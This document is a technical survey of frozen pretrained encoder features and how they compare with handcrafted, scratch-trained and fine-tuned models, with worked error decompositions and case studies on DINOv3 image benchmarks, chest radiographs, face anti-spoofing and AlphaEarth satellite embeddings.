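# Frozen pretrained features across many tasks: when they match task-specific features and when they fail

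## What frozen features are and what they are compared with

Frozen features are the numbers a pretrained model computes from an input, used for a new prediction task without changing the model. The model, called an *encoder*, turns an image, a molecule or a paragraph of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the *embedding* of that input. For example, a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can run them through an encoder trained elsewhere and fit a small predictor, called the *readout*, to the resulting vectors. Researchers have tried this on photographs, satellite maps, molecules, single cells, chest CT scans, DNA and text search, with very mixed results.

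We write φ for the encoder, x for an input and φ(x) for its embedding. Each task t has its own readout f_t, and the prediction is f_t(φ(x)). Training on a task changes f_t but not φ. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana and colleagues, 2026) gives typical embedding sizes for image encoders: 512 numbers per image for the small network ResNet-18, 768 for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Many encoders first produce one vector for each part of the input, such as an image patch or a word, and then combine these vectors into one. This combining step is called *pooling* and is usually plain averaging.

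The most common readout is a *linear probe*, a linear or logistic regression on the embedding. The *k-nearest-neighbours* (kNN) readout has no weights to fit. It finds the k labelled embeddings closest to the new one and predicts from their labels. *Fine-tuning*, by contrast, continues to train the encoder's weights on the new task, so φ changes and the features are no longer frozen.

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test data reaches the encoder or the readout during training, and it is hard to rule out when the pretraining set is huge. *Zero-shot* means using a model without task labels, but what this involves varies by field. Single-cell biologists use the term for analysing the raw embeddings, while in CT work it refers to scoring a scan against text prompts.

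### Origin and cost

The practice took hold in computer vision in 2013 and 2014, soon after convolutional networks began to win the annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, froze a network of the winning design and trained a linear classifier on the activations of a late layer. With 30 training images per class on the object dataset Caltech-101, they reached 86.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for a method that combined five handcrafted features. They also released the weights so that others could extract the same features without retraining. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took 4,096 numbers per image from another ImageNet network, OverFeat, and tested them on scenes, birds, flowers, human attributes and image retrieval. On 67 kinds of indoor scene they reached 69.0%, against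 64.0% for a pipeline whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. Without adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images, they reached only 58.4%. Handcrafted features were still better for retrieving pictures of sculptures, and networks that other groups had adapted to a task generally outperformed the frozen features.

Much of the appeal of frozen features is that they save computation and storage. Running the encoder takes the most computation, and with frozen weights it only has to run once per input. Donahue and colleagues processed about 40 images a second on an ordinary eight-core machine, so a million images would take about seven hours. If each embedding is 768 four-byte numbers, the million embeddings take up about 3 gigabytes. Each new task then requires only fitting a small regression. Fine-tuning for twenty tasks would mean twenty training runs, each with repeated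 forward and backward passes through the whole encoder, and up to twenty sets of weights to store and serve. With a frozen encoder, one pass per input can also feed all twenty readouts at prediction time.

The saving shrinks if the readout needs more than one vector per input. Razavian and colleagues made 16 versions of each training image, so each image required 16 passes. A readout that uses the separate patch vectors of ViT-B/16 needs 196 vectors per image, which increases the 3 gigabytes to about 600.

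### Four comparators

Whether frozen features are good depends on what stands next to them, and four comparators are in common use. They answer different questions.

*Handcrafted features* are inputs computed with rules that experts designed, such as vegetation indices for satellite images or molecular fingerprints for chemicals. They take little compute and often draw on decades of work. If frozen features outperform them with the same readout and labels, pretraining has supplied something useful that the rules leave out. Otherwise, there is little reason to run the encoder.

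Comparing frozen features with a network trained from scratch on the task's own labels tests whether pretraining helps more than learning features for that task alone. The better method can change with the number of labels, so a win at one sample size is weak evidence about another. The scratch network also needs to be tuned, because an untuned one is easy to beat.

The same encoder after fine-tuning is usually the hardest of the four to beat. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), fine-tuning gives the highest accuracy among the standard protocols but requires a prohibitive amount of compute for large models. A tie is therefore a good result for frozen features, because it suggests that the embedding holds what the task needs in a form the readout can use. Fine-tuned and scratch-trained networks both count as *task-specific models*,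 meaning models designed, tuned and trained for one task.

The remaining comparison is with an encoder that has the same architecture but random weights. It is needed because random layers can be surprisingly useful. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes at every stage of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers. A pretrained encoder with 2% error on those digits would therefore give no evidence that pretraining helped, because only the improvement over the random encoder can be attributed to what the model learned.

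### Three sources of error

When frozen features do badly, the cause may lie in the encoder, in the readout or in the supply of labels. Four levels of error make the split exact. Let R₀ be the lowest error that any predictor can reach from the raw input x, R₁ the lowest that any function of φ(x) can reach, R₂ the lowest within the allowed family of readouts (linear ones, say) given unlimited labels, and R₃ the error of the readout actually fitted to n labels. Then

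R₃ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂).

The terms on the right are the error from information that φ discarded, the error from information that φ kept but the readout cannot use, and the error from having few labels.

No readout of φ(X) can remove the discarded-information term, even with more labels or more layers. If φ maps two inputs with different labels to the same vector, every readout must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. The data processing inequality is the general form of this limit. If a label Y depends on the embedding only through the input X, then I(Y; φ(X)) ≤ I(Y; X), where I is mutual information, and further processing of φ(X) cannot increase its information about Y. Removing the term requires changing φ or giving the readout another view of the input.

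By the same inequality, an encoder can never add information, but it can make information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a hex dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that carries a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but is useless to a reader with limited computing power. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of permitted predictors. The usable information in an embedding is the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when predictors in that family may use the embedding instead of no input. By this measure, φ(X) can contain more usable information than X itself. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that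 this is consistent with the inequality, since the features only make existing information more accessible. A vector may also hold a label in such a nonlinear form that a simple readout gets little from it, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) shows how much of the information in frozen features a readout can miss. Each test image had one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, and the task was to identify the target's colour and shape from six combinations. Scoring used pairs of images that differ in the target, where chance is 2.8%. A readout on a single global vector from the frozen image encoder SigLIP got at most 3.5%. With the same frozen encoder, a readout that learned from the task labels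 how to weight the patch vectors before summing them got 93.5%, and one that received the target's true location got 99.3%. Averaging explains much of this gap. If the target touches M of N patches, a change in the target moves the average by only M/N of its effect on those patches, while every distractor moves the average too. The gap was smaller in absolute terms on natural photographs, with questions about the colour of one object among several of the same kind. Global vectors got about 4%, the learned weighting 17% and the readout given the location 33%, so the readout is evidently not the only source of error there.

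Whether lost information counts against φ or the readout depends on where one draws the line between them. A user who kept the patch vectors can still recover information that averaging removed, but a user who stored only the averaged vectors cannot. The choice of readout also affects how much of the available information an evaluation measures. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) notes that kNN on averaged vectors measures only what averaging exposes, whereas a trained probe can pick out and combine parts. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* explains that linear probes tend to understate encoders pretrained to fill in masked patches, because their useful information is spread over the patches.

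The error from having few labels is the easiest to overlook, and it can reverse a ranking of encoders. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) splits the errors of 169 image encoders on ImageNet into parts. Its "usability" term combines discarded and unreachable information, because the two often can't be separated in practice. In the best encoders since about 2019, the largest part has been the probe's generalisation error, which comes from having a finite number of labels. With all the labels, SwAV reached 76% accuracy and MSN reached 74%, but with three labels per class SwAV reached 37% and MSN 63%. Longer feature vectors tend to help with many labels and hurt with few. For MUGS, cutting the vector from 1,536 numbers to 384 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with all the labels and raised it by 8.3 points with three per class.

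Projecting frozen features onto fewer directions can also discard information that a task needs. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the directions that best separate the class averages, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 tests on broad categories but fell for all six encoders on 200 species of bird.

### A worked example

Least squares regression illustrates the trade-off between reducing dimensions and keeping signal. Suppose raw features have 1,000 dimensions and contain everything relevant, while frozen features have 64 dimensions and have lost some of the signal, which adds a fixed error of 0.05. Suppose also that the label noise has variance 1. No method can remove this noise, so we count only the error above it. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) sets out a standard approximation in which fitting d coefficients to n labels adds an error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise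 variance. The excess errors are therefore about 64/n + 0.05 for the frozen features and 1,000/n for the raw ones.

With 2,000 labels, the frozen features have a much lower error than the raw features (0.082 against 0.5), but with 50,000 they have a higher error (0.051 against 0.02). The curves cross where 936/n = 0.05, near n = 18,720. Past that point, each extra label helps the raw features more because the frozen features are already close to their floor of 0.05. The crossing point is very sensitive to this floor. If the encoder's floor were 0.005, the frozen features would keep the lower error until about 187,000 labels.

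The approximation holds when error is measured on the same fixed set of inputs used for fitting. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give exact formulas for fresh inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With d raw dimensions, r frozen ones and a representation loss B, the excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) for the raw inputs and B + r(σ² + B)/(n − r − 1) for the frozen features. B also appears inside the brackets because the lost signal acts as extra noise when the readout is fitted.

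| Labels | Frozen, approximate | Raw, approximate | Frozen, exact | Raw, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.082 | 0.500 | 0.085 | 1.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.111 |
| 50,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.020 |

The exact crossing is at 19,721 labels, so the rough figure was about 5% low. The approximation is much worse at 2,000 labels, where it gives only half the raw features' actual error. However, plain least squares is a poor choice for fitting 1,000 coefficients to 2,000 labels. A penalty on large coefficients would normally reduce that error, and the crossing would then come at fewer labels.

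Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, find the same pattern in a model whose features are learned in pretraining. After pretraining, their network, a stack of linear layers, keeps only the direction that its pretraining task needed. If the new task needs a direction at angle θ to that one, the frozen features have an error of sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2), which is the formula above with r = 1 and B = sin²θ. A floor of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees. Penalising the readout's weights does not lower the floor. In simulations with nonlinear networks, the error from training from scratch kept falling as a power of n while the error from frozen features levelled off, so the crossing appeared there too.

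They also found a region where frozen features beat scratch training even at 90 degrees, when the features have nothing to do with the task. The scratch network had no penalty on its weights and was fitting noise. Adding a penalty removed the effect, so irrelevant features can look useful when they are compared with a weak baseline.

Sudjianto and Burakov predicted whether a credit card complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would end in monetary relief. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random complaint with relief above a random one without. A logistic regression on weighted word counts got 0.77, a linear probe on a frozen language model got 0.79, and the same language model with small trainable updates to its weights got 0.80. One would expect this order with 64,000 labels and some lost signal. But the word-count model learned from 37,520 older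 complaints instead, and the adapted model took its vector from a different place in the text than the frozen one did. The gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 therefore reflect the age of the labels and the choice of pooling as well as the quality of the features.

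## Photographs: one image encoder for classification, segmentation and depth

The best evidence that one frozen encoder can serve many tasks comes from work on photographs. The strongest case is DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta with 6.7 billion weights (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). Its frozen features match or beat fine-tuned specialist systems on standard tests of object detection, segmentation and depth estimation, but only with readouts far larger than a linear probe.

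### Earlier evidence across many datasets

The 2014 tests covered a handful of datasets. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) compared 16 networks on 12 classification datasets. A network's ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with how well a logistic regression on its frozen features performed. This result depended on the training recipe, because several common regularisers raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much worse. On two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft models, pretraining gave little benefit over training from scratch.

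Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) introduced the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB. Its 19 tasks include classifying medical and satellite images, counting objects and judging distances, with 1,000 labelled images per task. The main scores come from fine-tuned encoders, so they are better evidence for pretraining in general than for frozen features. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP to match 400 million web images with their captions, then fitted linear probes to its frozen features on 27 datasets. The best CLIP encoder beat the best ImageNet-trained one on 21 of them.

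Encoders trained on images without labels or captions took longer to catch up. Siméoni and colleagues report that these encoders' best linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 38.2% in 2018 to 75.3% in 2020 and 86.5% in 2023. DINOv3 reached 88.4%.

### Training without labels

DINOv3 is trained using two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. From each photograph, the student gets two large crops and eight small ones, while the teacher gets only the large ones. The student is trained to bring its output for a small crop closer to the teacher's output for a large one. For a second loss, some patches of 16 by 16 pixels are hidden from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for each of them. The finished encoder produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every patch and another such vector, the *class token*, for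 the whole image.

This process uses no labels, but the benchmarks did influence the choice of images. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and used clustering to select 1.7 billion that cover many subjects evenly. They added images similar to those in established datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet images. In shorter trial runs, training the encoder on the final mixture instead of the raw pool raised a linear probe's score on plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) from 70.1% to 87.0%.

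ImageNet accuracy kept rising during training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 of the million training steps. The patch vectors were growing more similar to the class token, so they held less information about their own part of the image, and the vectors of unrelated patches became more alike.

The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, protects the similarities between patches. Take the patch vectors of one image, scale each to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. The product XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix, then holds the similarity of every patch to every other. An image 256 pixels square has 256 patches, so this matrix has 65,536 entries. The additional loss is

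‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of squared differences between the student's matrix (S) and that of an earlier checkpoint (G) whose patch vectors were still in good condition. The loss leaves the vectors themselves free to move. If a rotation R turns all of them in the same way, then (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ and the loss does not change.

Siméoni and colleagues turned this loss on only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In their ablation, the loss raised the ADE20k segmentation score from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint processed images at double resolution, which gives smoother patch features. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

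### Linear probes on patch vectors

Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel. The usual score is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each category, the intersection is the number of pixels with that category in both the prediction and the true labels, and the union is the number with it in either. The mIoU is the intersection divided by the union, averaged over categories. If a lamp covers 100 pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as lamp, 80 of them correctly, the score for lamps is 80/120, or 67%. The ADE20k dataset has 150 categories of things found in indoor and outdoor scenes.

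Depth estimation predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. The score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, expressed in metres, so a few large errors can raise it sharply. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, and KITTI contains street scenes recorded from a car.

These tests use a single linear layer as the readout, applied to each patch vector separately. For ADE20k, this layer has about 614,000 weights (4,096 × 150). The table gives results from Siméoni and colleagues, including ImageNet results from a linear probe on the class token.

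| Frozen encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k mIoU | NYUv2 RMSE (m) | KITTI RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 53.0 | 0.340 | 2.918 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PE-core | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 4.119 |

DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, has 1.1 billion weights. SigLIP 2 and PE-core were trained on image–caption pairs, and AM-RADIO was trained to imitate several other encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

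PE-core has the best ImageNet accuracy in the table and the worst score in every other column. The near-perfect correlation of 2019 therefore does not hold for tasks that need a prediction for each pixel. This is probably because a caption describes the whole image, so training to match captions does little to make each patch vector record what is in its patch.

On ADE20k, the linear probe scores 7.1 points below the best specialised result Siméoni and colleagues cite (63.0). That is close for one linear layer, but a user who needs the best segmentation would notice the difference.

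Siméoni and colleagues also trained a family of smaller encoders to imitate the large one, and these keep much of its quality. The version with 300 million weights scores 54.9 on ADE20k, one point below the large encoder, and uses about a twentieth of the computation per image. It loses more on indoor depth, where its error is 0.352 metres.

### Readouts with up to 927 million weights

Siméoni and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained much larger networks on top of it to compete with specialised systems. Their segmentation readout has 927 million weights, about 1,500 times as many as the linear layer. It scores 62.6 on ADE20k, or 63.0 when it averages predictions over several image sizes. The higher score equals that of ONE-PEACE, a fine-tuned system with 2.2 billion trained weights.

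The object detection test used the COCO dataset, where a system must draw a box around each object and name it. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the system finds with how many of its boxes are correct. It averages over 80 categories and several thresholds for how closely a box must fit. A readout with 100 million weights reached 66.1, against 66.0 for the best fine-tuned system in the comparison, which has 2 billion trained weights. On COCO-O, which has the same categories under more difficult visual conditions, the frozen system led 66.4 to 64.0.

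The 300-million-weight DINOv3 encoder was not fine-tuned, but the segmentation readout is about three times its size. That readout was trained on two other segmentation datasets before ADE20k's 20,000 training images. The detection readout was first trained on Objects365, a set of 2.5 million images with boxes. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans could not train either readout this way. Much of the 7.1-point gap on ADE20k came from the readout and its training, since the encoder's weights were the same in both tests. It is unclear how much came from the readout's size, because the larger system also used more labels, higher resolution and features from four layers of the encoder.

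These systems also cannot save computation by sharing one encoder pass among several tasks. Siméoni and colleagues' detector runs the encoder ten times per image, on nine windows and a reduced copy of the whole image. Segmentation and depth use other image sizes, so they cannot reuse those passes. Sharing a frozen encoder still means storing only one set of encoder weights and training without sending gradients through its 6.7 billion weights.

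The depth system also keeps the encoder frozen, and its readout was trained only on synthetic images. On NYUv2 its average relative error is 4.3%, against 4.4% for Depth Anything V2, a fine-tuned system built on DINOv2. Its error is higher than an older fine-tuned system's on one of five datasets, DIODE (25.6% against 18.2%). Siméoni and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for other 3D tasks, such as estimating camera positions.

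The detection, segmentation and depth results do not include a fine-tuned DINOv3, which would be the most demanding comparison for the frozen one. Most of the fine-tuned systems they do include have much smaller encoders. The results indicate that a frozen encoder with 6.7 billion weights can match a fine-tuned one with 1 or 2 billion, but they do not show whether fine-tuning DINOv3 would improve its own scores.

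### Encoders from 2026

*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) introduces VANE, an encoder with 1 billion weights trained to predict the features of the next video frame. With the same kind of linear probe, its error on NYUv2 is 0.329 metres, lower than the 0.352 of a DINOv3 version of similar size, but it scores worse on ADE20k, at 51.0 against 54.8. The comparison omits the largest DINOv3, which still leads on all three patch-based measures in the table above.

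VANE's clearest advantage is in recognizing motion. On Something-Something V2, a set of short clips categorized by movement, it scores 75.9%, while the similar-sized DINOv3 scores 63.1%. DINOv3 encodes each frame separately, so the readout has to reconstruct all the movement from still images. The gap remains even with a four-layer network as the readout.

Scores for frozen encoders are hard to compare across papers because papers use different readouts and different rules for choosing which result to report. *TuringViT* (2026), for example, describes training a multi-layer depth readout on frozen features for 20 epochs on NYUv2 and reporting the best validation result. Picking the best epoch on the same images used for scoring makes the error look smaller than it would be on new images.

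The best encoder also changes with the task. Shkolnikov (2026) fitted linear probes to predict angles from photographs and measured the share of variance the probes explained (R²). For finger joints, five encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, were practically tied at about 0.55. For the direction of a person's head, DINOv3 scored 0.61 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.46.

### Chest radiographs, fake faces and textures

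Fine-tuning clearly beats frozen features on chest radiographs. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 816,183 images from seven datasets in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. Features from the frozen DINOv3 with 6.7 billion weights did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with 86 to 89 million. On all six adult datasets, the best result came from a small convolutional network fine-tuned from DINOv3 weights. Its AUC, averaged over findings, ranged from 0.823 to 0.905. Pretraining on ordinary photographs was therefore useful for these datasets, but keeping the features fixed reduced performance.

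The number of labels probably contributed, since the adult training sets contain between 15,000 and 153,000 radiographs, enough for a fine-tuned network to learn features that are not needed for photographs. Detail also matters. Raising the input from 224 to 512 pixels helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, but hardly changed results for findings in large structures. A readout that receives only one vector per image can easily lose evidence that covers so few pixels. The frozen and fine-tuned networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

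An attacker may try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a printed photograph or replaying a video of someone else, so the system has to tell these from a live face. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), Lorenz, George and Marcel fitted linear probes to 24 frozen encoders on four datasets of such attacks. They measured error as the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of live faces rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

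When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the best encoder was InternViT-6B, with an average error of 1.6%, compared with 3.4% for DeepPixBiS, a specialist network trained for the task. InternViT's error rose to 32.0% when the test images came from a different dataset. The specialist failed in the same way, so freezing the encoder was not the cause. After training on Replay-Attack, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset's test images but had error rates of 47% to 61% on the other three datasets.

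The earlier split into three sources of error does not cover this failure, because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same population. Each dataset has its own cameras, lighting and kinds of attack. A frozen embedding can encode all of these, and a linear probe will use whichever of them separates live faces from fakes in the training set. Evidently, a probe with only about 3,000 weights can still learn the wrong cue. A larger encoder helped somewhat, as the smaller InternViT, with 300 million weights, had a cross-dataset error of 47.7%, which is close to guessing.

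Handcrafted features are still competitive on textures such as bark, fabric or wood. A classic descriptor, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with eight neighbours and assigns a 1 to each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 to the others. The eight bits form a number from 0 to 255, and the histogram of these numbers over the whole image is the feature vector. The histogram doesn't record where in the image each number occurred, but this matters little when the pattern is much the same everywhere.

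In *FLEX-LBP*, Alimoussa and El Kaid (2026) trained 90 parameters of such a descriptor, including the distance to the neighbours, on labelled data. They compared it with frozen features from ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with 23.5 million weights. With a one-nearest-neighbour readout, the version that learned only distances, angles and thresholds averaged 83.1% over six texture datasets, against 80.9% for ResNet-50. With a linear readout, the gap narrowed to 87.4% against 86.7%.

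These results only weakly favour handcrafting. Both leads depend on a single dataset of wood flooring, and ResNet-50 was better on two of the six datasets with either readout. The learned adjustments added 3.55 points with the nearest-neighbour readout, so the same descriptor with fixed settings would have averaged about 79.6%, below ResNet-50. However, a different fixed coding matched the learned version on average, which is the best argument for rules alone. ResNet-50 is also an old encoder, so beating it is weak evidence about DINOv3. Still, a histogram takes almost no compute, so it is worth including in comparisons on texture tasks with little data.

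### How pretraining decides what the features keep

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, use a simple model to show why some differences between inputs survive pretraining and others do not. Their encoder, one layer of random weights followed by a nonlinearity, is trained for a single step on a classification task. They then examine how well its features separate classes that were not in that task.

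For a pair of training classes i and j, the step changes the weights almost entirely along one direction in the input space. With equally large classes, this direction is

β = (mean of class i − mean of class j) / K,

where K is the number of training classes. The trained features of a new input x then have two main parts. One comes from the random starting weights, and the other depends on x only through the products βᵀx, one for each pair of classes. If two inputs have the same products, the learned part is the same for both and only the random part can tell them apart.

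For example, if the two training classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then β = (1, 0). Two new classes centred at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) have βᵀx = 0.5 and −0.5 at their centres, so training pushes their features apart. New classes centred at (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are further from each other, but both centres have βᵀx = 0.5, so they coincide in the learned part of the features. More training classes supply more directions, at most K − 1 independent ones for K classes, but these help only if the new classes differ along them.

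Experiments with trained networks on photographs of cars, birds and products mostly agreed with the theory. Unseen classes formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same domain, and adding more training classes helped only when they were related. The theory covers only one training step in a shallow network with class labels, so it can explain DINOv3 only by analogy.

Other results fit the analogy fairly well. In Shkolnikov's tests on finger joints, two encoders trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels explained 38% and 41% of the variance, against about 55% for the best encoders trained on captions or on images alone. Predicting ImageNet labels does not require a network to encode how far a finger bends. The amount of data also played a part, since training the second encoder on a larger labelled set raised the variance explained from 41% to 46%.

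Tasks that involve reading text are similar. DINOv3 was trained without text paired with images, and a linear probe on its features scores 87.5% on German traffic signs and 86.0% on a large set of logos. PE-core, which was trained with captions, scores 94.8% and 93.2%. DINOv3 does better at finding the same artwork in the Metropolitan Museum's collection, scoring 55.4 against PE-core's 10.6 on a precision measure with a maximum of 100. DINOv3's training matches crops of one photograph, which rewards recognising a particular object, whereas many different objects can share a caption.

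The most direct test changes only the pretraining task. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) does this with a network of roughly 300 million weights, trained without labels on ImageNet images using a method like DINOv2's. With the standard losses, a linear probe had a depth error of 0.474 metres on NYUv2. When the patches containing object boundaries were hidden and the losses stayed the same, the error was 0.481 metres. When the network also had to predict the position and direction of those boundaries, the error fell to 0.443 metres, and kNN accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.6% to 82.0%.

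## Satellite maps: a claimed win on fifteen tasks and the tests by others

Wheat and barley fields can look the same in a satellite image from any one day. They differ in how they change over a season, often in infrared or radar signals that ordinary cameras do not record. In *OlmoEarth*, Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv3 on classifying nine kinds of crop from the reflectance of a single pixel over time. Linear probes on all six versions of DINOv3 scored 31.3%, probably because they always predicted the most common crop. OlmoEarth, the team's own satellite encoder, scored 70.9% with only 90 million weights.

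The most ambitious claim for frozen features in satellite mapping is for AlphaEarth Foundations, an encoder from Google and Google DeepMind. Its developers compared it with nine other methods on 15 mapping tasks and reported that it consistently outperformed them. The design of their comparison supports this result fairly well. However, other researchers have often found that simpler satellite features work about as well, and fine-tuned encoders can do better.

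### One vector per 10-metre cell

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with about 480 million weights that produces 64 numbers for every 10-metre cell of land. Google has released these vectors for each year from 2017 to 2024 but not the encoder, so users cannot fine-tune it or run it on other dates. Each number takes up one byte, so one year of data for 2,000 square kilometres takes up about 1.3 gigabytes.

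The encoder's inputs are images from three satellite programmes. Sentinel-2 and Landsat record visible and infrared light, and Landsat also records heat. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud. Brown and colleagues also trained the encoder to predict data it never receives as input. These include vegetation heights from a laser on the International Space Station, elevation, monthly weather, gravity measurements that track stored water, and a land cover map of the United States. The training images came from about 5 million sites, which cover 1.1% of the world's land.

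Suppose the encoder processes a year of images of one field. The training procedure hides one image, and a small decoder network tries to reconstruct it from the field's vector, the date of the hidden image, and details such as the radar's viewing angle. Since the decoder gets the date and angle separately, the vector doesn't need to record them.

A second copy of the encoder processes the same year with some of the images missing, sometimes including everything from one satellite or from half of the year. If μ is the vector from the full set and μₛ the vector from the reduced set, the penalty for disagreement is

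(1 − μ · μₛ) / 2.

Every vector has length one, so the penalty is 0 when the two vectors are identical and 1 when they point in opposite directions. This training should make the vector change very little when clouds or a failed satellite leave gaps in the record.

The loss also penalises similarity between the vectors of unrelated places, which keeps them spread out. A final term with a very small weight brings each vector closer to a language model's embedding of text about the place. The text comes from Wikipedia articles with coordinates and from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a database of species sightings.

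### Fifteen evaluations and nine other methods

Brown and colleagues built 15 evaluations from public data. They count 11 datasets, but their supplement describes ten. Eleven of the evaluations require predicting a category, such as one of 40 land cover types in Europe, whether land in eight African countries is cropland, or one of 39 genera of trees in the United States. Two require predicting a quantity, and two require detecting whether a place has changed between one year and the next.

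Each evaluation has three training sizes: one label per class, ten per class, and a maximum that varies from 49 to 300. The readouts are kNN with one or three neighbours, and a linear probe. For classification, the score is *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The other methods are three kinds of designed features, three learned encoders and three controls. Brown and colleagues included the controls to see how well location alone, or an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, would perform.

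| Method | Kind | Numbers per cell | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composites | Designed | 16 | Typical reflectance and radar signal over the period |
| CCDC | Designed | 56 | Seasonal curves fitted to each Landsat band |
| MOSAIKS | Designed | 1,024 | Responses to random image filters |
| SatCLIP | Learned | 256 | Coordinates, encoded to match satellite images |
| Prithvi | Learned | 768 to 2,304 | Up to three satellite images |
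| Clay | Learned | 768 | Images with their place, date and wavelengths |
| XY | Control | 4 | Latitude and longitude |
| XYZ | Control | 5 | Latitude, longitude and elevation |
| ViT | Control | 1,024 | Colour images, encoded by an ImageNet network |

CCDC, short for Continuous Change Detection and Classification, shows how much knowledge can go into designed features. For each band it fits the curve

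a + bt + Σₖ [cₖ cos(kωt) + dₖ sin(kωt)], with k = 1, 2, 3,

where t is time and ω corresponds to one cycle per year. Eight coefficients for each of seven bands give 56 numbers, which describe when a field turns green, how strongly, and whether it is changing from year to year.

MOSAIKS involves no learning. Brown and colleagues' version draws its filter weights at random, applies the filters to each image, keeps the positive part of each response and of its negative, and averages over the surrounding area. It therefore serves much the same purpose as an encoder with random weights.

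### Where AlphaEarth leads

With the most labels, AlphaEarth reduced error by an average of 23.9% compared with the next-best method on each evaluation. In a typical case, detecting land cover change, AlphaEarth had a balanced accuracy of 78.4% and MOSAIKS 72.0%, so the error fell from 28.0% to 21.6%, a reduction of 23%. Among the 11 classification tasks, only the lead on Ethiopian crops was within the margin of uncertainty.

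The average reduction was 10.4% with ten labels per class and 4.18% with one. Judging by intervals of about 90%, AlphaEarth was clearly ahead on only eight of the 15 evaluations with ten labels per class and five with one. Many methods performed close to chance with so few labels, which left little room for any of them to lead. The claim that AlphaEarth makes good maps from sparse labels is therefore best supported for tens to hundreds of labels per class. Brown and colleagues themselves call adequate performance with one or ten labels per class an unsolved problem.

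The method that came second to AlphaEarth varied by task. CCDC was next best for Canadian crops and African cropland, where the timing of growth is informative. SatCLIP was next best for American trees, MOSAIKS for global land cover, and Clay for both European tasks. More surprisingly, controls came second on two tasks, ahead of several purpose-built satellite encoders. Coordinates and elevation were next best for oil palm plantations, and the ImageNet network was next best for land use in the United States. AlphaEarth's consistency is probably more useful in practice than the size of its lead on any one task, since a user doesn't have to guess which method will suit a new map.

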